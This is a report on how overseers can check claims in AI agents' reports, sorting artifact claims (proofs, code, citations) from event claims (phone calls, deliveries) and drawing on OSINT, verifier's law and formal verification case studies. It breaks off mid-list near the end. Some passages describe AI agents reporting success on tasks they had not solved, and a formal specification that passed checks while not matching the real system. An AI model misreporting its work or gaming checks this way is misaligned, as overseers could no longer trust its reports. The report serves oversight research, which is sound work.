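# Checking what AI systems say: claims about artifacts and claims about unobserved events

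## Why some AI claims are quick to check and others are not

Many AI systems now work as agents, which carry out a person's task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a phone line, and then write a report. The overseer is the person, team or system that judges the agent's output and decides whether to accept or reward it. Suppose an agent that runs errands for a small wholesaler ends its report with two sentences: "The attached program sorts the list" and "The supplier confirmed the delivery by phone." Each is either true or false, but the overseer has to do very different work to check them.

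To check the program, the overseer runs it on the list and examines the output. The items must be in the right order, and they must be exactly the items that went in. A few lines of code can test both conditions in under a second, and the overseer doesn't need to understand the program or trust the agent that wrote it. Checking that the program sorts every possible list takes more effort, because no set of trial runs covers every case. In *LLM verification*, a short essay on how language models change the effort needed for checking, Cunningham (2025) likewise says it is easy to verify that code passes a specific test but hard to verify that it fulfils a specification.

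The overseer can't check the claim about the phone call by running something. Rereading the claim doesn't show whether the call took place, so the overseer has to look for evidence the call left behind. A phone record could show that a call to the supplier's number lasted three minutes, but not what anyone said. A recording would show what was said, but it might not show whether the speaker was authorized to promise a delivery. Without either, the overseer can call the supplier, which takes five minutes if the right person is at her desk and two days if she is on leave. If the overseer wants to know on Tuesday whether the goods will arrive on Thursday, she can't be certain until Thursday.

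The sentence about the program is an artifact claim, which is a claim about an object the overseer has and can inspect, run or look up. The sentence about the phone call is an event claim, which is a claim that something happened, or will happen, that the overseer did not or cannot observe directly. A trace is anything an event leaves behind that someone can examine later, such as a recording, a log entry or a crater.

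These are working terms rather than standard ones, but others have made similar distinctions. Cunningham separates "internal" properties, for which human judgment is the ground truth, from "external" properties, which depend on facts about the world, and treats the internal ones as easy to verify and the external ones as hard. Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* reports a similar distinction from a discussion among people who moderate online content. Their impression, which was not based on measurement, was that AI tools do relatively well when the image or text itself settles the matter, as with nudity, and far worse when the answer depends on outside context, as with misinformation.

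*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes a verifier as a function V(x, y) that takes a task x and an answer y and returns a verdict. For an artifact claim, x and y contain what the verifier needs, at least in principle. The truth of an event claim also depends on a third term, the state of the world somewhere else, which the verifier can access only through traces. This report adds the third term to the paper's scheme, in which a task counts as unverifiable when competent people disagree about the right answer. The phone call does not fit that category, because everyone agrees on what would make the sentence true. The overseer cannot check it directly because they were not on the call.

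Anyone who plans the checking will want to know two quantities. Checking cost is the money and labour needed to establish whether a claim is true to a stated standard. Checking delay is the time between the claim and the moment when someone establishes its truth. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, fold both into one formula:

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback latency ÷ expert's experience

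Feedback latency is the time it takes for an outcome to become known, from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital investment. It multiplies the cost of verification because whoever vouched for the result stays liable for as long as an error could remain hidden. Experience lowers the cost, since an expert can often anticipate an outcome, but it also raises the wage, so hiring a better expert does not always make verification cheaper. This is a modelling assumption, not an empirical finding. In practice, it helps to treat cost and delay separately. Waiting until Thursday to see whether goods arrive costs almost nothing, but spending more would not give the answer any sooner.

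### Investigators, overseers and training

Some people establish facts about distant events for a living. Open-source investigation, or OSINT (from "open-source intelligence"), does this with publicly or commercially available material such as videos, satellite images and records. *Turning OSINV inside the machine* (Di Salvo, 2026) recounts how journalists have used it to reconstruct events in conflict zones and to document human rights violations and environmental harm. A standard manual is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) published with the University of California, Berkeley. It explains that international investigators often arrive late or not at all because legal and political permission can take years, states refuse access, and few investigators have police powers where the crimes took place. They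 therefore work from traces, asking who published an item, whether anyone has altered the file, and whether its content fits what they can establish independently. Geolocation, for instance, matches buildings or terrain in a picture to a real place, and chronolocation works out the time, perhaps from the length of the shadows.

Even careful work on a trace can fail to establish whether it records the event. Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt* describes a video that Iranian state media circulated in June 2025, apparently of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tehran. Nobody disputed the strike. Fact-checkers matched the buildings and declared the video genuine, but specialists in AI detection found signs of manipulation, and the disagreement remained unresolved. The overseer of an AI agent has to make the same kind of inference,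 but often without access to the relevant evidence. OHCHR classes information obtained by communicating with other people online as closed-source, and much of the evidence that would settle whether the supplier's phone call took place is similarly private. The investigators' reasoning applies to such cases better than their search techniques do.

Scalable oversight is AI researchers' name for methods of supervising AI systems whose work the overseer could not fully check unaided. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that the more central difficulty is having far too many actions to check, even though people could assess any one of them given enough time, rather than having actions no human could ever understand. The aim is then better judgment for each hour of human time. For example, Trębacz (2025) reports in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code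 at Scale* that by late 2025 OpenAI had a model review every proposed change to its internal code, and that more than 80% of developers' reactions were positive, though this measures approval rather than accuracy. *Confirmation bias a challenge for scalable oversight* (2026) reanalysed earlier experiments that seemed to show simple methods succeeding, and found that the human evaluators had probably benefited from knowledge the models lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

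Another hour with a piece of code usually helps a reviewer understand it better, but another hour with an event claim, such as the sentence about the phone call, doesn't help the reviewer learn what happened. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* distinguishes low throughput, where the budget covers too few judgments, from high latency, where the judgments arrive too late. Late judgments can leave agents idle while they wait for approval, and they make training less effective if the model keeps learning in the meantime.

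Developers also use overseers' verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model repeatedly attempts a task, a verifier scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, describe this as a self-improvement engine that runs only as far as the verifier's coverage allows. The verifier may be a program, such as a set of tests or a proof checker, or a person. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people label the model's behaviour as good or bad, and *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding* notes that they sometimes do so with the help of chat assistants. Because people cannot score every attempt, developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their judgments. In all these cases, the algorithm uses the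 verdict even when it is wrong. If overseers accept "the supplier confirmed by phone" without checking, training makes such sentences more likely whether or not any agent placed a call.

### Asymmetry of verification and "verifier's law"

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a July 2025 blog essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, is the best-known statement of how checking shapes what AI learns. Asymmetry of verification means that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku can take a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly check a finished grid against the rules. Adding two 900-digit numbers is roughly symmetric, since checking the sum means doing it again. Other tasks take longer to verify than to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of only bison and broccoli takes a few seconds, but finding out whether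 it benefits the general population would take years.

*Verification Is the Real Capability* (highlearningrate, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's Fable model helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939. The conjecture is that a map built from polynomials is reversible if a certain determinant of the map is a non-zero constant. Checking the counterexample takes two short calculations, one to confirm that the determinant is a non-zero constant and one to confirm that two different inputs give the same output. This is a more striking case than sudoku because mathematicians had failed to settle the question for 87 years, yet a reader can check the answer without knowing how the model found it.

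Experiments with language models show that checking an answer is easier than producing one for some tasks but not others. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared how well models solve tasks with how well they judge proposed solutions. Judging was easy relative to solving for tasks such as Sudoku and 3SAT, a type of logic puzzle. It had no such advantage for factual recall, because verifying an answer took essentially the same knowledge as producing it. Facts that are available on the web are easier to check. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted how many times models used their tools on difficult search questions. It found that verifying an answer mostly took less work than finding one, and that the gap widened as the questions got harder. How easily a claim about an event can be checked therefore depends a good deal on whether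 the event left a trace that the checker can find.

Preparation can also make checking easier. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a set of test cases for a programming problem. Someone does the tedious work once, and after that each new answer is quick to check. The nearest equivalent for the phone call is a recording, but someone has to set that up before the agent dials.

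Wei concludes that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional" to how verifiable the task is, and calls this "verifier's law". Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The essay divides verifiability into five components, and the wholesaler's two sentences differ greatly on them.

| Property | What it requires | "The attached program sorts the list" | "The supplier confirmed the delivery by phone" |
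|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Mostly, though people may argue over what counts as "confirmed" |
| Speed | Checking takes a few seconds | Yes | Only if a clear recording or message is to hand |
| Scale | Many checks can run at once | Yes | Not if each check means ringing a supplier |
| Low noise | The verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution | Yes, for the list tested | Not from a phone record alone, which shows contact but not content |
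| Continuous reward | Solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed | Partly, by the share of test lists sorted correctly | Hardly |

Claims about events usually have an objective truth, unlike matters of taste, but checking them tends to be slow, hard to scale and noisy. Their lack of a continuous reward does little to set them apart, since Wei concedes that most AI benchmarks also mark answers simply as right or wrong, and suggests averaging over many examples. The diet claim is hard to check in the same three ways as the phone call claim. A trial takes years, needs many participants, and gives a noisy answer because people differ and do not always eat what they are told to.

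Noise is the property whose effect researchers have quantified. Reddy and Karmakar consider a model that writes N candidate answers and a checker that picks the one it scores highest. Let ρ be the correlation between the checker's scores and the answers' true quality. If both follow a joint normal distribution, the expected gain from picking is exactly ρ times the gain from a perfect checker, so a checker with ρ = 0.5 gets half the benefit from the same number of answers. To match a perfect checker choosing among N answers, it needs about N^(1/ρ²) candidates when N is large, which for ρ = 0.5 is the fourth power of N. At small N the formula overstates the penalty, by up to 24 times in their simulations. The exact proportion also failed to hold outside the idealised model. One artificial checker with ρ near 0.5 achieved only about 0.32 of the perfect checker's result, while real language models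 acting as judges, with ρ near 0.12, achieved 0.74. In every setting, however, more faithful checkers gained more from extra candidates. The result concerns selection among finished answers rather than training itself, but training relies on the same step.

Verifier's law is much looser than this. It is an informal generalisation, and "proportional" has no defined units. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The sample therefore includes very few hard-to-verify tasks, so it cannot show that AI does worse on them. Reddy and Karmakar offer a somewhat better comparison. They observe that recent gains have been concentrated in mathematics, code and formal proof, which have reliable verifiers that take few resources to run,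 though these fields also differ from law or medicine in other ways. The mechanism is still plausible, because fast, accurate verdicts let a model take many learning steps, each with a strong signal.

Whether a claim is about an artifact or an event also doesn't settle how hard it is to check. A program is an artifact, but *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* points out that showing it has no security holes can require a full audit. An overseer can confirm a delivery, which is an event, at a glance if the pallet is in their own warehouse. An overseer with a long report and a limited budget would still gain a lot from a rough rule for predicting which sentences will be slow or expensive to check. How well does the distinction between artifacts and events provide such a rule, and if it does, what should overseers do differently?

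## Splitting an AI answer into claims and sorting them

An overseer can't usefully label a whole report as an artifact claim or an event claim, because even a single sentence often contains both. The first job is to take it apart, and open-source investigators do this before they search for anything. Take the sentence "This video shows police using tear gas at a protest in Madrid on 10 June 2026." It reads as one claim, but an investigator would list at least six:

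- the item is a video of something that happened in front of a camera
- the people in uniform are police
- the cloud is tear gas
- the crowd has gathered to protest
- the street is in Madrid
- the recording dates from 10 June 2026

The investigator needs different evidence for each part of the claim. Uniforms and vehicle markings help to identify the police, but smoke from a flare can look much like tear gas, so that part may need witnesses or spent canisters. A street sign is evidence of the place but not the date. The time of the first upload shows only that the video was recorded by then. A local newspaper can confirm that there was a protest in Madrid that day, but the video might show a different one, so the investigator has to establish each part for this video.

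An investigator who has matched the street but not the date can then report the place as verified and the date as unverified, instead of giving the whole sentence one verdict. The list also makes it easier to see how small doubts add up. If she is 95% sure of each of the six parts, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole sentence is true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Errors often occur together, as when someone relabels an old video from another city and gets both place and date wrong, and the chance is then higher, though it can't exceed 95%. It also can't fall below 70%, because six 5% risks add up to at most 30%.

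### Splitting the supplier report

Suppose the wholesaler's agent files this report on Tuesday: "The supplier's invoice comes to £4,180. Clause 7 of the contract gives us a 5% discount if delivery is late. I phoned the supplier this morning and the sales manager confirmed the order. She promised delivery on Thursday."

The first sentence contains a claim about the attached file, that its total is £4,180, and a claim about the past, that the supplier issued it. It also implies that the company on the invoice exists, which the overseer can check in a public register. The second sentence contains a claim about the contract's text, that clause 7 includes a 5% discount, and a claim about an event, that both sides signed this version. The third makes four claims: the agent called the supplier's number, somebody answered, that person was the sales manager, and she confirmed the order. The last sentence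 reports a promise, but the overseer mostly cares about what it implies, that the goods will arrive on Thursday. That could turn out to be false even if the sales manager made the promise sincerely, for example if the lorry breaks down.

Each item on the list should make sense on its own. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) prepared claims from 92 machine-written news stories by replacing pronouns with names, adding times and places that were clear from the context, and dropping sentences too vague to check, such as one about a tennis player having a great match. A story typically yielded 10 to 20 claims. In the agent's report, "She promised delivery on Thursday" would become "On Tuesday morning the supplier's sales manager told the agent that the goods would arrive on Thursday of the same week."

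The list covers only what the agent reported. SciConBench, a benchmark of more than 9,000 scientific questions with expert-written conclusions, checks for omissions by splitting both the AI's conclusion and the experts' into single facts. It then scores precision, the share of the AI's facts that are right, and recall, the share of the experts' facts that the AI included. The wholesaler has no expert account of the phone call to compare with the agent's report, but she can write down beforehand what a full report should cover, such as whether the supplier has changed the price.

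### Five groups of claims

After splitting the report into claims, the overseer can sort them by where the evidence is. The costs and delays below are rough estimates for a small firm.

| Group | Example from the supplier report | Usual check | Rough cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object in hand | The attached invoice totals £4,180 | Open the file and add up the lines | A minute or two of staff time | Minutes |
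| Public record | The company on the invoice exists | Look it up in the company register | A few minutes, perhaps a small fee | Minutes, or days if the register is out of date |
| Past event with independent traces | The agent called the supplier's number on Tuesday morning | Compare the phone company's record with the report | Up to an hour, or more if someone has to release the record | Minutes to weeks |
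| Past event known only from the speaker | The sales manager promised delivery on Thursday | Ask her, or look for something she did as a result | Little to ask, but the answer may settle nothing | Minutes to never |
| Future outcome | The goods will arrive on Thursday | Wait and look | Almost nothing, apart from the cost of being wrong | Until Thursday |

Claims can move between groups. If the sales manager sends an email repeating her promise, the promise has an independent trace. If the phone company deletes its records after a year, the call is then known only from the speaker's account. The first row describes the usual case, but some claims about objects in hand are also hard to check, such as a claim that a program is secure.

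The same file can belong in two rows, depending on the claim. When the agent reports that the invoice totals £4,180, the claim is about the invoice itself, and an overseer can check it by opening the file. But if the agent attaches the invoice to show that the supplier billed the firm, the file is evidence of an event, and adding up its lines doesn't show where it came from. An overseer who confirms the total and marks both claims as checked has checked only the first.

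The other claim needs authentication, which means showing that an item is what someone says it is. Authentication doesn't show that the item's contents are true, since a supplier can issue a genuine invoice for goods it never sent. To check whether the goods were sent, the overseer needs corroboration, meaning support from sources that don't depend on one another. The warehouse's own delivery book would provide this, unlike a second copy of the invoice from the same agent.

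### Four questions about the evidence

Classifying a claim as an event claim gives only a first guess at how hard it will be to check. For a better estimate, the overseer can ask what evidence the event left, who holds that evidence, how hard it would be to fake, and when it will become available.

The phone call left an entry in the phone company's records, the sales manager's memory of it, and possibly a note in the supplier's order system. The phone company has no stake in whether the wholesaler's agent did its job, so its record is better evidence than a call log the agent wrote. The supplier's evidence falls between the two, because the supplier is independent of the agent but may prefer not to admit that its sales manager promised Thursday. If the agent's log is the only trace, the call belongs in the fourth row of the table, however detailed the log is.

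How hard a trace is to fake matters because a trace is useful only if it would probably look different had the event not happened. Anyone with an image model can make a convincing invoice in seconds, but altering a phone company's records requires access to its systems, which an errand agent should not have. Good evidence can still arrive too late to be useful. An itemised phone bill may be excellent proof that the agent placed the call, but if it comes at the end of the month, the wholesaler will already have found out about the delivery by checking the warehouse.

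These questions predict how much work it takes to check a claim better than the two labels do, because they also help identify old, unobserved events that someone can check in minutes.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

In 2000 the US standards agency, NIST, published a set of elliptic curves, equations that now support much of the web's security. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, gives their form as

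y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

and explains that the suspicion was about b. Nearly every value of b should be safe, as far as anyone knows, but in principle someone could choose one that weakens the encryption. The designers therefore derived b by putting a published number, called a seed, through a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can steer the result. A dishonest designer could still have tried seed after seed until one produced a weak curve. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and it had put a backdoor into another cryptographic standard.

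That b followed from the seed was an artifact claim, and anyone could confirm it. Any account of where the seed came from was an event claim, and for years the only evidence was the memory of Jerry Solinas of the NSA, who died in 2023. He wrote in 2014 that he had hashed a humorous English sentence but could no longer remember which. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes a recollection that the sentence was something like "Bob and Jerry rule" and that the colleague who wrote the code had also forgotten the details.

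In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its Claude model had found a different answer. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, who had offered a prize for the solution three years earlier, wrote his own version of the procedure and confirmed it. For the curve called P-256 it runs as follows:

1. Take the computer's clock time, in seconds since the start of 1970. Here it is 871,696,354, or 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.
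2. Use that number to start drand48, an ordinary random number generator.
3. Cut the generator's output into blocks of 20 bytes and try each block as a seed, rejecting those that give an unsuitable curve.
4. The 1,842nd block is the seed that NIST published.

Chance can't plausibly explain the match. Two years contain about 2²⁶ seconds, and every seed on Valsorda's list appeared within the first 2¹³ blocks, so the procedure could have produced at most about 2³⁹ different numbers. A seed is 160 bits long. The probability that one of those numbers would match a given seed by chance is about 2³⁹ ÷ 2¹⁶⁰, or 2⁻¹²¹.

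Finding the procedure was much harder than checking it. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) reports that earlier searchers, including Anthropic employees, had followed the story about the joke sentence and found nothing. Owen recounts that Claude noticed that the first bit of every 32-bit word in some related seeds was zero. This would happen by chance about once in 5,810 cases, and it fits a generator that returns only 31 bits at a time. Everyone had a copy of the exact number the event left behind, and nobody could have faked the match, so the only thing missing was the right guess about how to use the number.

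Recomputing the seed shows which number started the generator, but not whether it came from the clock, since someone could have typed it in. Valsorda responds by bounding the harm such a choice could have done. If the NSA had been free to pick any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 usable candidates, it would have had 2²⁶ × 2⁴ options, or barely 30 bits. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to plant a weak curve that used 70 bits, or about a trillion times as many options. The overseer of an AI agent can sometimes rule out harm in the same way, without establishing exactly what happened.

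Valsorda lists 21 seeds that pass all the known tests. The standards used 10 of them, and nobody has found out why the others were left out. One suggested explanation is a bug in the original software. Cook concludes that Solinas chose the seeds in good faith and misremembered how. The recomputation supports the narrower conclusion that the procedure left too little freedom for the attack people feared.

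The method worked because the generator always gives the same output from the same starting state, there were few enough starting states to try, and the exact output survived. An AI agent's computer simulation can meet all of these conditions if the overseer keeps the code, the data and any random seed, but a phone call meets none of them.

### Studies that sort claims by type

*What do people want to fact-check?* (Ghafouri, Sallami and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,473 statements that people were unsure about and entered into an AI fact-checking tool. The statements came from 457 participants who passed an attention check, out of 1,025 recruited. A language model labelled 64.3% of the statements as directly verifiable from data, records or observation, 14.3% as indirectly verifiable through expert interpretation or modelling, and 21.4% as unverifiable. In a sample from FEVER, a widely used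 set of test claims based on Wikipedia, the model labelled 95.5% as directly verifiable and only 3.1% as unverifiable. A fact-checking system could therefore do very well on FEVER with little practice on claims that are harder to verify.

The 21.4% includes some claims that can't be checked yet but will be checkable later. The labelling model's instructions classify predictions without a current empirical basis as "unverifiable", and one of their examples is that JD Vance will run for president in 2028, which anyone will be able to check easily by the end of that year. Value judgments account for only about 3 of the 21.4 percentage points, since they made up 4.5% of all statements and the model labelled 63% of them unverifiable. Statements about the future made up another 8.7% of all statements, so even if every one of them was labelled unverifiable, roughly 10 points would remain. The instructions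 also count rumours without evidence as unverifiable, so some of the remainder may be ordinary claims about the past for which the evidence is inaccessible.

These figures are approximate because no person checked the model's labels. The instructions also used the same examples for "direct" and "indirect", so the split between those two categories deserves little weight. The statements came from people with questions, so an agent's report on its own work could have a very different mix.

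Yao and colleagues studied whether the type of claim predicts how well a language model can judge it. Two 2024 models, GPT-4o and GLM-4, wrote 92 stories from prompts containing deliberate errors about what happened, when, where or to whom. The researchers extracted 1,337 claims, had both models judge each one from memory, and searched the web themselves to determine which were true. They also separated states, such as a tennis player's nationality, from events, such as a final played on a particular day and court.

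The researchers conclude that models are better at judging states than events, but the gap depends heavily on how they asked. In one setting, each model answered five times with some randomness, and the researchers took the majority answer. GPT-4o then failed to give a verdict on 16% of the state claims in its own stories and 55% of the event claims. When it answered only once, with less randomness, it failed to give a verdict on 47% of the state claims and 45% of the event claims. The other three pairings of writer and judge had gaps of 24 to 49 points in the first setting and 4 to 7 points in the second.

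Whether a story was local or national made a more consistent difference. Across all the pairings and settings, the models failed on 31% to 51% of claims from national stories and 74% to 87% of claims from local ones. A failure was a wrong verdict, no verdict, or a right verdict for a wrong reason. Local stories may contain more events, so the two effects could overlap. Still, the result fits the idea that what an event left behind matters, since far more people write about an Olympic opening ceremony than about a free rave in Watertown, Massachusetts.

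True claims were also easier to judge than false ones. When GPT-4o judged its own stories with a single answer, it gave no verdict on 11% of the true claims and 56% of the false ones. An invented event leaves no traces, so a checker who finds nothing has to estimate how likely that would be if the event had happened. One story described a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts. A real eruption would have produced thousands of reports, so their absence is nearly conclusive evidence that it didn't happen. But a phone call to a supplier usually leaves no public trace, so an empty web search is almost no evidence about whether the agent made it.

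Giving GPT-4o search results for these claims reduced the share without a verdict from 45% to 16%. Correct verdicts rose from 49% to 69%, but wrong ones also rose, from 4.7% to 13%. On true claims, correct verdicts fell from 87% to 67%. Yao and colleagues suspect that when a search finds nothing, the model guesses that the claim is false. That guess worked well in their experiment because 76% of the claims were false. In a report whose claims are mostly true, it would wrongly flag many of them as false.

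An evaluation of Kosmos, an AI system for scientific research, reports accuracy by type of statement. Kosmos takes a dataset and a research question, spends up to 12 hours running analyses and reading papers, and writes reports that cite code or a publication for every statement. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, asked scientists to judge 102 statements from three reports through their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

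| Type of statement | Closest of the five groups | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Object in hand | 85.5% (47 of 55) |
| Literature review | Public record | 82.1% (23 of 28) |
| Synthesis | None, because it is an inference from other claims | 57.9% (11 of 19) |
| All | | 79.4% (81 of 102) |

With only 19 synthesis statements, the true accuracy for that type could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The system's developers also ran the evaluation and chose the three reports. Even so, the drop is large enough that overseers should list inferences separately when they split a report.

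In one Kosmos run, the analysis was sound but an inference went further than the data allowed. Kosmos received measurements of chemicals in the brains of 17 mice, some of which the experimenters had allowed to cool. It concluded that cooling made the brain recycle nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and ruled out the brain making more of them from scratch. Its figures for the main chemicals almost exactly matched those of the human researchers. But the dataset contained only the amounts present, and Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out new production would take measurements over time. Rerunning the analysis, or doing any other computation on the dataset, also cannot settle whether the laboratory kept one group of mice at 36 °C, which is an event claim.

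If the wholesaler's agent had added "The supplier is reliable", the overseer would need to check the facts behind that judgment and whether they are enough to support it. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, did something similar for Kosmos's work on three problems in radiation biology. They reconstructed its analyses and compared each claim with results from random sets of genes. A reported correlation can be reproducible and still mean little if randomly chosen genes correlate just as strongly.

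## Checking artifacts: proofs, code and citations

An overseer who has a proof, a program or a cited source can usually check something about it within minutes, but she may overestimate how much that check establishes. A program can pass every test and still be insecure, and a citation can lead to a real article that doesn't support the sentence that cites it.

### Running a proof through a proof checker

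Mathematicians traditionally check a proof by reading it, which can take months. In June 1993, Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic, several mathematicians had been examining the proof for two months when one asked a question that exposed a critical gap. Wiles spent about a year closing it.

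A proof checker such as Lean takes over most of that reading. Someone first rewrites the theorem, its definitions and its proof in Lean's language, spelling out every step. A program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. In September 2026 Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's theorem that a team of Claude agents had written in 11 days. It runs to 13 million lines, but the overseer doesn't have to read them. She does the following instead:

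1. Read the formal statement of the theorem and the definitions behind it, and decide whether they match the claim in ordinary language.
2. Run Lean on the whole proof and confirm that the kernel accepts it.
3. List the assumptions the proof uses. Lean allows authors to leave a gap with a placeholder or add axioms of their own, so nothing should appear beyond the standard axioms.
4. Compare the formal statement with one that somebody else wrote earlier.

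Anthropic reports that Lean accepted the Fermat proof, that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and that a comparison program matched its statement to the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics.

A pass establishes that the theorem, as written in Lean, follows from the definitions and axioms, but the Lean version may not match the original claim. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) retells an example from another research team, which gave an AI translator a deliberately false step: "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The translator's Lean version made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. The paper also cites a study in which 89.5% of an agent's graduate-level statements compiled in Lean, but only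 60.5% were faithful to the original mathematics.

The checking software can have faults too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean displaying its usual blue checkmarks beside a short, nonsensical proof of the theorem. The fault was in a function that cuts up strings of text, not in the kernel's logic, and Lean's developers have fixed it. An overseer with a lot at stake should recheck a proof with an up-to-date version of the software and preferably with a second, independent checker.

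### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Doing two in turn gives another member of the collection, and each can be undone. Finite groups break down into simple groups somewhat as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification theorem lists every finite simple group: some infinite families, plus 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) notes that the proof still had a gap when mathematicians announced its completion in 1983, and that a 1,221-page work filled it in 2004.

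In October 2026 Axiom Math released a complete Lean version. According to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the result has about 43.1 million lines. Translating the articles exposed many errors, most of them minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. There were also 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. Huxiu reports that a step in Walter's 1986 proof of that theorem fails for the group PSL₂(49). Axiom then worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to prove a new theorem that filled the gap.

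The faulty step had been in print for 40 years, so expert reading was a weaker check than it had seemed. But the theorem is true even though its proof was wrong, as Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. When a proof fails a check, the overseer learns that the argument doesn't work, but the claim may still be right.

Reading the formal statement is harder here than for Fermat's theorem, because it depends on definitions of the sporadic groups and of 16 infinite families of groups. If a definition left out a real simple group, the theorem would be false and the proof should fail. A definition that is too loose is more dangerous, because the theorem would be easier to prove and would rule out less. Lean also can't confirm that the work took 24 days or that agents wrote the code. Those are event claims, and the evidence for them is Axiom's account and whatever records it kept.

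### Running a program against tests

Suppose the wholesaler wants to check the sorting program more thoroughly than by trying it on one list. She could proceed like this:

1. Write down what the program should do, including with repeated items and an empty list.
2. Choose some inputs and work out the right outputs before looking at the program's.
3. Run the program on a machine that the agent can't alter, and compare.
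4. Break the program on purpose and confirm that the tests now fail.

The last step catches tests that pass whatever the program does. The choice of inputs matters just as much. For example, a sorting program that wrongly deletes repeated numbers will still turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3 and pass. Testing it on 2, 2, 1 reveals the fault, because it returns 1, 2. If those numbers were order quantities, one customer's order would be missing.

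When a program passes a test, that shows that this version gave the right outputs for the inputs tested on the machine used. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that a reviewer who sees passing tests may not know whether those tests exercised the relevant behaviour. Jarmak also reports a set of 1,750 runs covering 50 tasks and four models. One model submitted work in all of its runs, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

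Automated tests easily miss some mistakes because nothing visibly breaks. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs, in which software violates the implicit rules for how it should work. For example, a billing program that applies a 5% discount twice runs without errors, and only someone who knows the discount should apply once can write a test for the mistake.

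Fuzz testing feeds a program a stream of machine-generated inputs, far more than a person could write out, and watches for crashes. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem turned existing fuzz tests into statements for Claude to prove. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs reuse. The proofs cover 239 of the points at which fuzz tests feed data into the libraries, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains. For each of these points, the kernel of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, confirmed that on any input under 64 MB the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

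The number of different inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. But the guarantee covers only inputs under that size, and only single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most phones and laptops use other processors, which run different compiled code. Claude also patched bugs it found along the way, and a proof that needed a patch doesn't cover the unpatched copies already in use. A library that turns a photograph into the wrong picture without crashing would still satisfy the property.

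These proofs do have one advantage over many others: they concern the compiled program. Often an AI model writes a simplified description of the code and proves things about the description. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a widely used data store, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd.

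Publicity about a proof can also overstate what it covers. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) examines a bug in a system whose developers had announced a project to formally verify "all of the core" components. The proofs covered one kind of correctness for certain instructions, under listed assumptions. An overseer who hears that software is "formally verified" should therefore ask for the theorem and its assumptions before asking whether a checker accepted the proof.

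### Opening a citation

Suppose an agent writes, "Anthropic has proved that 123 open-source libraries contain no bugs," and cites the EconoTimes article. The overseer can check the citation in four steps:

1. Search for the article and confirm that it exists, with the same title, publisher and date.
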